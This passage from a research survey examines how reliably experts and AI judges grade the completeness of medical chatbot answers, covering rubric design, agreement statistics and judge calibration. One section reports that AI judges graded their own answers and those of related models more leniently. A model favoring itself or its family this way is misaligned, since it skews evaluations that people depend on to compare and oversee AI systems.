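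An experiment could measure how much this remedy helps by giving half the raters a rubric that names the reader, giving the other half the same rubric without that sentence, and comparing the two groups' kappas.

### A visible list of required points

Raters agreed fairly well on completeness in a study that showed them what each answer should contain. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) tested ChatInvent, an AI assistant at AstraZeneca that designs molecules and plans how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded its answers to 30 questions. The rubric defined completeness as recall, meaning how much of the information that should be in the answer is there. A note beside each answer gave the raters that information, and they chose between "not complete", "partially complete" and "complete".

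Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness. For relevance, clarity of structure and adherence to scope, it was between 0.12 and 0.27.

Part of that gap comes from skewed grades. By majority vote, none of the 30 answers failed on relevance or clarity, so the raters had almost no bad answers to agree on. Completeness probably varied much more, since an AI judge rated only 43% of the answers to another 70 questions complete. The study also had no human grades for correctness, so it can't show whether the list brought agreement on completeness up to the level of agreement on correctness.

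The raters read the rubric for scope differently, and skew does not explain the low kappa there. One rater marked a single answer "below target" and another marked 13. The scale was also flawed because its three grades, "below target", "on target" and "above target", put the good grade between two opposite failures. If one rater thinks the assistant did too little and another thinks it did too much, both reject the answer, yet a weighted kappa counts this as the worst possible disagreement. An answer can also fail both ways, by skipping a step the user requested and adding one nobody wanted, and the scale has no grade for that. Two yes-or-no questions would fix both problems: did the assistant do less than the user asked, and did it do more? Raters would still need a definition of what the user had asked for.

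Even with the completeness scale, raters had to decide for themselves whether an omission mattered. Granqvist and colleagues compared the majority grades with those of an AI judge, which was stricter on seven answers. In four of the seven, the answer's table lacked a column showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. For two of those four, a rater noted that the column was missing but still graded the answer "complete".

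Marking each point as essential or optional would settle such cases in advance. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divided the checklists for a Chinese medical benchmark into core and secondary requirements, but did not test whether this made people agree more.

### Yes-or-no criteria

With yes-or-no criteria, raters no longer have to decide whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3, but the discharge letter study shows that this alone is not enough. Its clinicians answered 61 yes-or-no items on layout, such as whether a requested section was there, and could check the original prompt for comparison. They also answered 33 items on content, such as whether the admission date was correct, and after each "no" they had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or invented.

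| | Layout | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 61 | 33 |
| "Yes" verdicts | 88% | 78% |
| Median share of clinicians with the same verdict | 96.8% | 83.9% |
| ICC, mean verdict of all 31 clinicians | 0.961 | 0.908 |
| Implied ICC, one clinician | 0.44 | 0.24 |

A share of 83.9% means that 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same verdict. With that split, only 72% of pairs of clinicians agree.

Deschepper published Fleiss' kappa only for the content items, where it was 0.22, so the last row of the table compares content and layout by the ICC of a single rater. With yes-or-no verdicts and this many items, that ICC is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For layout, it is 0.961 ÷ (31 − 30 × 0.961) = 0.44. For content, it is 0.24, which matches the published kappa for "yes" against any kind of "no". The clinicians therefore agreed better on layout even after a correction for chance, although the layout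 verdicts were more skewed.

Graders agreed about as poorly on missing information (kappa = 0.20) as on invented information (kappa = 0.24), and the confidence intervals overlap.

This is probably because many content items still left clinicians to decide what should be included. To judge whether the medication section was complete, for example, a clinician first had to decide which drugs belonged in it. Agreement was lowest for that section, with a median of 69.4% of clinicians giving the same verdict. The prompt included the instruction "show temporary medication", and clinicians differed on what that covered.

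The criteria in *ClinConsensus* are more specific. Each case has 30, and many name a particular drug, dose or laboratory threshold. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, separately judged whether answers from 11 AI models met these criteria, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Zheng and colleagues report a mean macro-F1 of 0.77 for agreement between the groups. This measure averages the overlap of the "met" verdicts and the overlap of the "not met" verdicts. Because both groups marked slightly more than half the criteria as met, 0.77 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.54. That is well above the 0.24 for discharge letters, but the raters, answers and tasks were all different.

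The physicians often disagreed when an answer left a point implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A checklist therefore needs a rule for implied statements. In an example from *DocLens*, a human-written note records that a patient's lungs are clear, with no wheezes or other abnormal sounds, while an AI note records only that the lungs are clear. A doctor knows that clear lungs rule out wheezes, but a rater who looks for the word "wheezes" would mark it as missing.

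### One vague item, rewritten

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. A typical rubric would have experts grade the answer's completeness as incomplete, adequate or comprehensive. A checklist for this question could look like the one below, which assumes the reader is an adult without medical training who is deciding what to take today.

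| Does the answer do this? | Status | What could happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Say that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Essential | The patient takes both |
| Tell the patient not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor or pharmacist | Essential | The patient takes both |
| Name a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care, such as black stools | Essential | The patient seeks help too late |
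| Name a painkiller that is usually safer, such as acetaminophen | Optional | The patient stays in pain or guesses |
| Explain why ibuprofen adds to the risk | Optional | Probably nothing |

Suppose the answer is "No, the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. Acetaminophen is usually a safer choice." On the three-grade scale, one expert might call it adequate and another incomplete, and their grades wouldn't show why. On the checklist, they would agree that it names the danger and an alternative but leaves out the signs of bleeding. They might still disagree on the second criterion, because the answer says no without mentioning a doctor or pharmacist. A short rule, such as "a clear warning not to take it also counts", would resolve this.

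Researchers then have to combine the verdicts on single points into a grade for the whole answer, and small disagreements about those points add up in the grade. A study that calls an answer incomplete whenever an essential point is missing should therefore report agreement on that final verdict as well as on the separate criteria.

### Grading omissions by harm

Two projects from 2023 scored omissions fact by fact, using language models that are now obsolete. In *DocLens*, GPT-4 split a human-written clinical note into single claims. Completeness was the share of those claims that an AI-written note also contained. Medical experts estimated this share themselves from the same list of claims. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.76, so they ranked the notes similarly but may have given different percentages. Every claim counted equally, whether it concerned a heart murmur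 or a minor detail.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weighted omissions by how much they mattered for working out the diagnosis. Their software extracted facts from a conversation between a doctor and a patient, found which ones an AI summary had left out, and classed each omission as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1). In one example, a tired and dizzy patient's summary lacked five facts. Her low hemoglobin, a likely clue to the cause, counted for 1 point, more than half of the total of 1.8. Her slightly reduced heart function counted for 0.5, and a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing problems counted for 0.1 each.

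How important a detail is depends on the case. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip to Vermont could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks transmit.

Three doctors checked 51 facts, and Cohen's kappa for the pairs of doctors was as follows:

- whether the summary included the fact: 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74
- how important the fact was: 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62

Agreement on importance was only slightly lower, but this result probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-4 had apparently filled in the importance labels beforehand, and the doctors could change them. They may have agreed partly because they left the same suggestions in place. They also disagreed in cases with no obvious right answer. For example, one patient with an injured leg avoided stairs. Two doctors called this fact critical and one called it only important, perhaps because other facts already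 showed that she had trouble walking.

Separating the two questions is useful even if agreement does not rise, because researchers can then see whether experts missed a gap or differed about its seriousness. The weights remain a value judgment. With the weights above, ten trivial omissions lower the score as much as one critical omission, and few doctors would accept that. A veto avoids this problem. In the text-generation part of *LLMEval-Med*, an answer that fails on safety counts as unusable however good it is otherwise. Researchers could treat the omission of an essential point the same way. The criteria in *ClinConsensus* have no weights, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not reflect how serious an error is.

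### Pilot rounds

Raters can read the same sentence in different ways without noticing. In *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation* (Brake and Schaaf, 2024), three medical experts and two other reviewers judged 80 AI-written clinical notes. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18 for coherence, which required the treatment plan to be reasonable given the patient's history.

The researchers found out why when they debriefed the reviewers. Two of the medical experts had marked a note as incoherent if the plan left out a problem from the history, so they were in effect grading completeness. The other three reviewers had looked only for contradictions, which in effect meant grading correctness. The written definition supported both readings, since under it the plan must not contradict the history, but a history of depression should also lead to something about depression in the plan.

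Cohen's kappa for the two experts who interpreted the criterion the same way was 0.45. Their shared interpretation probably helped, because they were not generally more consistent with each other than the full panel of five reviewers was. On whether the note kept to the same body part, their kappa was 0.42, against 0.41 for the panel, and they agreed less than the panel on the patient's age and gender. But a shared interpretation did not guarantee agreement. The two reviewers without medical training had both looked for contradictions, and their kappa was 0.16.

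The misunderstanding also affected the result. The notes came from two designs: a single model that wrote the whole note, and three models that each wrote one section. Reviewers who looked for contradictions preferred the single model, while those who looked for omissions preferred the set of three. Averaged over all five reviewers, the two designs had almost the same share of "coherent" verdicts, 68.0% and 68.5%.

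A pilot round could have exposed this before the main study. Each rater grades about ten answers alone, the group discusses every disagreement, and the researchers rewrite the rubric wherever it can be read two ways. Brake and Schaaf made the rule explicit by instructing an AI judge to fail any plan that never addresses a condition from the history.

Training graders to use the software is not enough. The Flemish clinicians had a manual, a live demonstration, a question session and a list of answers to common questions, but many still did not follow the instructions for marking errors. Brief grading practice is not always enough either. In the comparison of ChatGPT with an online forum, the orthopedic surgeons calibrated their grading on two examples but reached only fair to moderate agreement.

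Discussion can also make agreement look better than it is, because raters who regrade the answers they have just discussed may remember what the group decided. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa on new answers that each rater grades alone. Even then, the panel may share an unwritten convention that other experts in the field would reject, so having a second panel grade using only the written rubric would be a stronger test.

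### Refining a checklist

Zheng and colleagues piloted checklists of different lengths. Lists with too few criteria missed the core of a case, while too many criteria made the grades depend on minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the researchers used 30 for every case. A physician other than the author reviewed each case, and senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening.

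*LLMEval-Med* revised its checklists by studying answers on which people and an AI judge disagreed. Final agreement on whether an answer was usable was 92%, but without a figure from before the revisions, it is unclear how much they helped. This method also carries a risk, because the quickest way to raise agreement is to delete the criteria that people dispute, and some of those may matter most.

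Language models can now draft the lists. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives a model rules for writing criteria. Each criterion should test a single requirement, state clearly what counts as a pass, and make sense without the other criteria or any outside source. The model drafts five lists for a task. The software keeps the list that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak one's, then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones.

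One step checks the list of criteria for omissions. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, and a second model, which sees only the question and this answer, reports what is missing. Relevant gaps become new criteria. Human authors could do the same by writing the shortest answer that passes their checklist and asking a colleague whether a patient could safely rely on it.

The method suits comparisons between models better than judgments of completeness. Tkachenko and colleagues want to leave out basic criteria that every existing model meets, since they don't distinguish between models. But a warning about bleeding, for example, is still essential to a complete answer even if every chatbot gives it.

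Tkachenko and colleagues tested the lists by ranking eight models' answers to each question, once with the software's list and once with an expert's. The average rank correlation was 0.43 across four benchmarks. The software evidently does not replace the expert, and they recommend that experts always review its lists. The correlation is hard to judge without knowing how closely the rankings from two experts' lists would match.

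### Would another expert write the same list?

A fixed list of requirements moves part of the disagreement from the raters to whoever writes the list. The kappa of 0.63 in the drug discovery study measures how consistently five people applied requirements that someone else had chosen. Raters using another team's list might have agreed with one another just as closely but given different grades.

The best way to test whether it matters who writes the rubric is to have several experts separately list the points a complete answer to each question should cover, before they see any answers. Researchers could then count the points the lists share and grade the same answers with each list. If the grades barely change, the differences between the lists are harmless.

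Indirect evidence suggests that the lists would differ considerably. To set a standard for their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases and other physicians grade them against the checklists. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (34%), so they lacked about two-thirds of what the checklist writers wanted to see. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that physicians' own answers do not score highly on HealthBench's physician-written criteria either.

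This doesn't prove that physicians disagree about what is necessary. People try to think of everything when writing a checklist but want to be brief when writing an answer. The researchers had also discarded cases in which AI answers met more than half the criteria, which left the more demanding checklists. But if a competent physician's answer fails most of a checklist, many of the checklist's points are probably optional and should be marked that way.

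Experts' lists can also contain mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry questions because some of the experts' criteria were vague or required inconsistent numerical precision. Ten physicians checked a sample of the material in *LLMEval-Med* and judged 86% of it factually correct. High agreement among the raters would not reveal such mistakes.

### What a reliable list can miss

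ChatInvent's graders had a clear definition of completeness, but it gave absurd results when the researchers later tested harmful requests. The assistant rightly refused to design chemical weapons resembling a nerve agent. Because a refusal contains none of the information the definition expects, the AI judge, which applied the same definition, scored correct refusals as incomplete. Human raters who followed the rubric exactly would have agreed perfectly with the judge.

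Ordinary questions raise a milder form of the problem. Doctors who write a checklist for the warfarin question will rightly concentrate on bleeding. The patient, who already has back pain, may care most about what to take instead, which the checklist above treats as optional. An answer could therefore meet every essential criterion without telling the patient what to take instead. Researchers could find such gaps by involving patients in drafting the list.

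Researchers can also let raters note points that are missing from the list. The discharge letter study ended each evaluation with an open question where clinicians could note blind spots that the prompt had not covered. Agreement on such a question will be low because each rater may think of something different, so the answers should not count toward the grade and should only be used to improve the next version of the list.

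## What does low agreement mean for scores, model comparisons and AI judges?

When experts often disagree, a single grade is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer. An average over many experts or many answers is more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors that the experts share or consistent differences between them.

### One expert's grade and a panel's average

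Suppose the single-rater ICC for completeness is 0.30. Averaging the grades of *k* independent raters keeps the differences between answers and divides the variance from rater disagreement by *k*. If *r* is the single-rater ICC, the reliability of the average is:

reliability of the mean = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. With three raters, an ICC of 0.30 becomes 0.90 ÷ 1.60 = 0.56. With five it becomes 0.68, and with ten 0.81. Going from one rater to three adds 0.26, but going from five to ten adds 0.13.

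The formula also gives the number of raters a study needs. Ten raters are enough for a reliability of 0.80 if the single-rater ICC is 0.30. The six chest surgeons in the pectus excavatum study had a single-rater ICC of about 0.15 for completeness, so a panel like theirs would need 23 raters to reach the same reliability.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman-Brown formula on a dataset in which 13 people rated 353 word pairs for similarity in meaning. The ICC was 0.59 for one person's rating and 0.95 for the mean of 13. To check the effect of averaging directly, they collected two new sets of 13 ratings for the same pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two sets and 0.940 between the means. The Spearman-Brown prediction, which used only two ratings per pair, came close to the observed values.

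Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in grades of search documents. Alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grade, but the reliability of panel means was 0.802 (95% interval 0.778 to 0.823). Most documents had three grades, and the formula predicts 0.80 for three raters. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found the same pattern when people graded language models' interpretations of quoted remarks. The single-rater ICC was between 0.49 and 0.55, and the researchers considered only the averaged ratings acceptable.

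Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure and the panel figure. The formula does not apply to majority votes on yes-or-no questions, but researchers can recruit two panels and calculate kappa between the panels' majority verdicts.

### How many answers does a comparison need?

Most studies use expert grades to compare chatbots, and unreliable grades make these comparisons less precise. If the raters' errors are independent, the variance of the observed grades equals the variance of the answers' true quality divided by the reliability. The number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to that variance, so it is inversely proportional to the reliability.

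For example, suppose the true completeness of each chatbot's answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 grades, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 grades at the usual 5% significance level. If each chatbot answers different questions, they need these numbers:

| Raters per answer | Reliability | Answers per chatbot | Grades per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 1 | 112 | 112 |
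| 1 | 0.30 | 373 | 373 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 199 | 597 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 164 | 820 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 138 | 1,380 |

With more raters per answer, a study needs fewer answers but more grades in total. If questions are cheap and expert time is expensive, grading more answers once each is more efficient than grading fewer answers several times. Some answers still need several grades so that researchers can calculate reliability. Chatbots are usually compared on the same questions, so the relevant reliability is that of the difference between two chatbots' grades on the same question, which researchers have to estimate separately.

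Random error on a numerical scale makes the measured difference between two chatbots noisier but does not change its expected size. Low agreement is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a finding of "no difference" than to doubt a large, statistically significant difference. In small studies, however, significant differences tend to be exaggerated, because only differences that chance has enlarged are big enough to reach significance.

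Errors in yes-or-no verdicts shrink the expected difference between two chatbots' scores. Suppose 80% of one chatbot's answers and 60% of another's are truly complete. If experts wrongly reject 10% of complete answers and wrongly accept 30% of incomplete ones, they will call 78% and 66% complete. The difference falls from 20 percentage points to 12. In general, the expected difference equals the true difference times the gap between the share of complete answers that experts accept and the share of incomplete answers they accept, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. This assumes that experts make mistakes equally often for both chatbots. If one chatbot writes fluently enough to hide its omissions, the errors could reverse the ranking.

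### Differences in strictness

If a lenient expert grades all of chatbot A's answers and a strict one grades all of chatbot B's, the measured difference between the chatbots includes the difference in the experts' strictness. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded the same 168 images, and their mean grades ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. If the strictest grader had graded one model's images and the most lenient another's, two equally good models would have appeared to differ by 0.44.

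Even small differences in strictness between graders matter, because they don't average out over thousands of answers as the noise in individual verdicts does. In the HealthBench data, the standard deviation of physicians' general strictness was about seven percentage points. If one randomly chosen physician graded all of one model's answers and another graded all of an equally good model's, the two models' scores would differ by about eight percentage points on average.

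Researchers can have every expert grade both chatbots' answers, so that each expert's strictness affects both equally. If that is impossible, they can assign answers to experts at random and use enough experts for each chatbot to average out differences in strictness.

AI judges can have a similar bias toward particular models. Philipp and colleagues compared models' verdicts on their own answers with unrelated models' verdicts on the same answers. Four of the five models were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient toward themselves, and the fifth was 4 points stricter. Models also favored other models from the same family in five of six comparisons. The estimates came from 3,800 questions and all their confidence intervals excluded zero, so a larger sample would not have made the biases disappear.

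### Disagreement about what completeness means

Averaging grades cannot settle a dispute about what an answer must include. Suppose five of ten experts think an answer about Accutane must mention avoiding pregnancy for a month after treatment, and five think this is unnecessary. The first five grade the answer "incomplete" (1) and the others grade it "comprehensive" (3). The mean is 2, which means "adequate" on the scale, although no expert chose that grade. A second panel with the same split would produce the same mean, so an average can be reproducible without representing any expert's judgment.

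Two panels of graders can each be reliable and still measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analyzed 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each graded. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' grades but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average grades were reliable, but the experts' grades predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did. A reliability coefficient for either panel would not have revealed this difference. Narayanan concludes that a figure for agreement between a judge and people means little unless the paper identifies the panel.

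One response to low agreement is to keep the full distribution of grades instead of a single "correct" one. James describes research that does this because disagreement can reflect real ambiguity or different perspectives. For the Accutane answer, a hospital would learn more from "half the specialists think essential advice is missing" than from a mean of 2. Keeping the full distribution also preserves the grades of a minority who may have noticed a danger that the others overlooked.

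Some disagreements are mistakes, which adjudication can correct by having another expert review the disputed grades. If one expert overlooked a missing warning and would change the grade after seeing a colleague's comment, keeping both grades treats an oversight as a difference of opinion. A hospital also has to make a yes-or-no decision about publishing an answer, so it needs a way to resolve split grades. The main objection is that the adjudicator may simply add another personal standard.

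How researchers handle a disagreement should depend on what the experts dispute. An adjudicator can check whether an answer mentions a drug or whether a claim is true. Whether patients need certain advice is partly a value judgment, so researchers should either settle it in the rubric beforehand or report the results under each standard. If chatbot A beats chatbot B under every standard, the comparison does not depend on how the dispute is settled.

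### How closely can an AI judge match an expert?

Researchers usually test an AI judge by correlating its grades with human grades. Unreliable human grades limit this correlation even if the judge is perfect. Suppose each expert grade is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the judge always gives the true quality. The correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's is then the square root of the expert grades' reliability. At a reliability of 0.40, the correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63.

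If the judge's grades also contain random error, the expected correlation is lower:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human grades)

Statisticians call this reduction "attenuation". The table shows its effect when one expert's grade has a reliability of 0.40. The last column shows the expected correlation for an expert outside the panel.

| Human reference | Reliability | Perfect judge | Another expert |
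|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean of 3 experts | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Mean of 5 experts | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mean of 10 experts | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

An AI judge that correlates at 0.60 with a single expert could therefore be nearly perfect, while the same correlation with the mean of ten experts would leave much room for improvement.

The table also shows how an AI judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. Two experts correlate at 0.40 because both make errors, so a judge with smaller errors can correlate more closely with each of them. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of grading language learners' fluency, found that one rater's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters. The theoretical limit for a perfect scorer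 was 0.99, so software could beat a typical rater and still be far from perfect.

In the image-grading study, the AI judge agreed with the human raters slightly better than they agreed with each other. Its grades had a correlation of 0.698 with the mean of the four raters, while each rater's correlation with the mean of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The comparison favors the judge a little, because a mean of four grades is more reliable than a mean of three. The researchers also sampled images evenly across the judge's score levels, which may have raised its correlation.

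Even the square-root limit depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to the experts' errors. A judge tuned on one expert's past grades could learn that expert's habits and exceed 0.63 without being better at recognizing complete answers. The correlation would also rise if the judge and the experts all mistook length for thoroughness.

Noise in human grades does not always explain an AI judge's poor results. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, and their mean grade had a reliability of 0.996. A perfect judge's correlation with that mean would therefore be limited to 0.998, so random human error could explain almost none of a judge's disagreement with the raters.

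An AI judge may also give different verdicts when it grades the same output again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the same summaries to check whether each summary was factually consistent with its source. Alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. These models are old now, but the test is easy to repeat with any judge. Majority voting reduces only random variation, so it won't correct a judge that misses the same omission in every run.

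### Do AI judges notice what is missing?

AI judges seem to match people better on correctness than on coverage of the main points. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares grades from seven AI judges with human grades on the same collection of summaries Narayanan used. The correlations were 0.55 to 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance, which is whether a summary includes the important points and leaves out the rest. But attenuation could explain part of the gap if people graded relevance less reliably.

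DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested directly whether judges can find incomplete medical answers. They used two datasets:

- MedExpert has 540 chatbot answers to 108 questions about pregnancy care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could do. An answer counted as incomplete if an omission was worse than mild, which was true of 34% of them.
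- From HealthBench, the researchers took 1,281 single-question conversations, each with a prepared "ideal" answer and a clinician's checklist. An answer counted as incomplete if it met less than 75% of the criteria, which was true of 77% of them.

Llama 3.3, the medically trained OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini served as judges. Each used a three-grade scale, a five-grade scale based on potential harm, and a checklist. The researchers also tried versions of the two scales that added graded examples and an instruction to look for missing information.

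AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AI judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians using the judges' scores would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

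These figures exclude the checklist results on HealthBench, where AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. The judges there applied the clinicians' own criteria, but GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference verdicts. The result therefore mainly shows that language models apply a given checklist in similar ways. On MedExpert, the judges had to write their own checklists, and AUC was only 0.50 or 0.51. This fits the idea that the hard part is knowing what to include in a checklist.

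Adding examples made the judges flag many more answers as incomplete. With the three-grade scale, the share of incomplete HealthBench answers that Llama flagged rose from 4% to 47%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a lower threshold for calling an answer incomplete, not to a better ability to tell incomplete answers from complete ones. The evidence for this is mixed, since Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 in that test while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

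The researchers then compared the reasons for the verdicts. In 8,725 cases, the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete. They named the same omissions in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping ones in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge listed as missing any advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as preeclampsia, that would make it unsafe. Software that rewrote the answer to fix only the omissions the judge listed would not have added the clinician's warning.

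When only the AI judge called an answer incomplete, it had usually flagged something the clinician considered optional (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When only the clinician called an answer incomplete, the judge had usually missed the omission (49% to 77%). Examples helped the judges detect more omissions, but the judges also dismissed omissions as unimportant more often.

The 24.6% figure has no human baseline, because DeLucia and colleagues did not measure how often two clinicians who both call an answer incomplete would name the same omission. Experts' lists often differ. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, classified the reasons and counted a match whenever a judge mentioned the clinician's concern, however many other gaps that judge listed. A judge could therefore do well by listing every possible gap. The 8,725 cases pool all the judges and rubrics, so the same answer can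 appear many times.

Noise in the reference verdicts probably lowered the AUC too, but it is unlikely to explain results so close to chance. Suppose two clinicians' verdicts had a kappa of 0.40, their errors were independent, and each clinician called the correct share of answers incomplete. A perfect judge would then reach an AUC of about 0.82 when scored against either clinician's verdicts. Even with a kappa of 0.20, it would reach 0.72. A more serious concern is whether the HealthBench verdicts were valid. 77% of the "ideal" answers failed the standard, so it may include much that patients do not need.

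### Newer judges

The three judges are well behind current models, so these results are little evidence of what the best judges can do now. More recent judges have come close to experts on correctness. In Philipp and colleagues' study of German exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with 0.709 for the average physician against the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616. A majority vote of five judges did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone. On AI-written surveys of scientific literature, the judge in *DeepSurvey* had a kappa of 0.646 with experts, who had 0.696 with one another.

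The German judges had a much easier task than looking for omissions in medical advice, because the answers were short and a reference answer showed what each should contain. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined to judge an answer, even on the hardest questions, where physicians often declined. A fair test of current judges on completeness would repeat the MedExpert comparison with them and have at least two clinicians independently list the omissions in each answer.

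### Errors that everyone misses

When researchers compare an AI judge with experts, they assume that the experts found most of the errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026) show in *Beyond Majority Vote* how wrong this assumption can be, even when the raters agree. They collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked each section for factual errors.

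Pairs of these annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, although alpha was only 0.15. They were unanimous on 77% of the 1,741 sections that made factual claims, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections. The answers therefore appear to have had almost no clear errors.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no annotator had flagged. They sent adjudicators these sections, along with the 402 on which annotators disagreed and 43 others. One group of adjudicators were medical experts, and the other were fact-checkers who looked for published evidence. Both groups decided that most of the sections contained errors.

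| Reference | Share of errors found by one annotator | Share found by GPT-5 | Share of GPT-5's flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotators only | – | 83% | 2% |
| With medical experts' decisions | 21% | 71% | 90% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 20% | 80% | 90% |

About 98% of GPT-5's flags seemed to be false alarms when compared with the annotators' unanimous labels, but 90% were right according to the adjudicated verdicts. The annotators had agreed with one another because they had all missed the same errors.

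The adjudicated verdicts are also uncertain. Two medical experts who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05, partly because they found errors in nearly all sections. Adjudicators read the comments of whoever had flagged the section, and a persuasive comment may have swayed them. Some also counted missing information and bad citations as errors, which the first annotators had not been asked to do. But the adjudicators saw only 35 of the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had accepted, all from cases where the researchers had tried to induce an error, so the true number of errors could be even higher.

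Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, the dataset that DeLucia and colleagues used. Medical experts reviewed a small sample of sections in which GPT-5 had flagged an error and the original clinicians had marked none, and they agreed with 78% of the flags. Some of these errors were trivial or outside the scope of the original task. The review covered only false statements, but clinicians who overlooked them could have overlooked omissions too. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms about completeness may therefore have been correct.

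### Correcting a judge's scores

Researchers can use an AI judge to grade thousands of answers and correct its average with a smaller number of human grades. In the simplest version, experts grade a random sample of the answers, and researchers subtract the average difference between the judge's grades and the experts' from the judge's overall mean. If a judge's mean completeness grade is 2.6 over 1,000 answers, and it grades 0.3 higher on average than the experts on a random 50, the corrected mean is 2.3. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both the judge's mean and the estimated difference.

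*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends making this correction however well the judge agrees with people, using at least 30 human grades for each model and measure, and tuning the judge on separate answers. It also advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human grades is below 0.2. When experts disagree, even a perfect judge can fall below that threshold, because its squared correlation with one expert's grades equals the reliability of those grades. For example, one chest surgeon's completeness grades had a reliability of 0.15, so a perfect judge would fail when compared with one surgeon but pass when compared with the mean of all six, which had a reliability of 0.52.

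The correction makes the judge's average match what the experts would have given, including any errors the experts share. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also adjusts for human errors, but its method requires knowing how often people wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers. It also assumes that people and the judge do not tend to make mistakes on the same answers, which would be false if an answer had an omission that is hard for everyone to notice.
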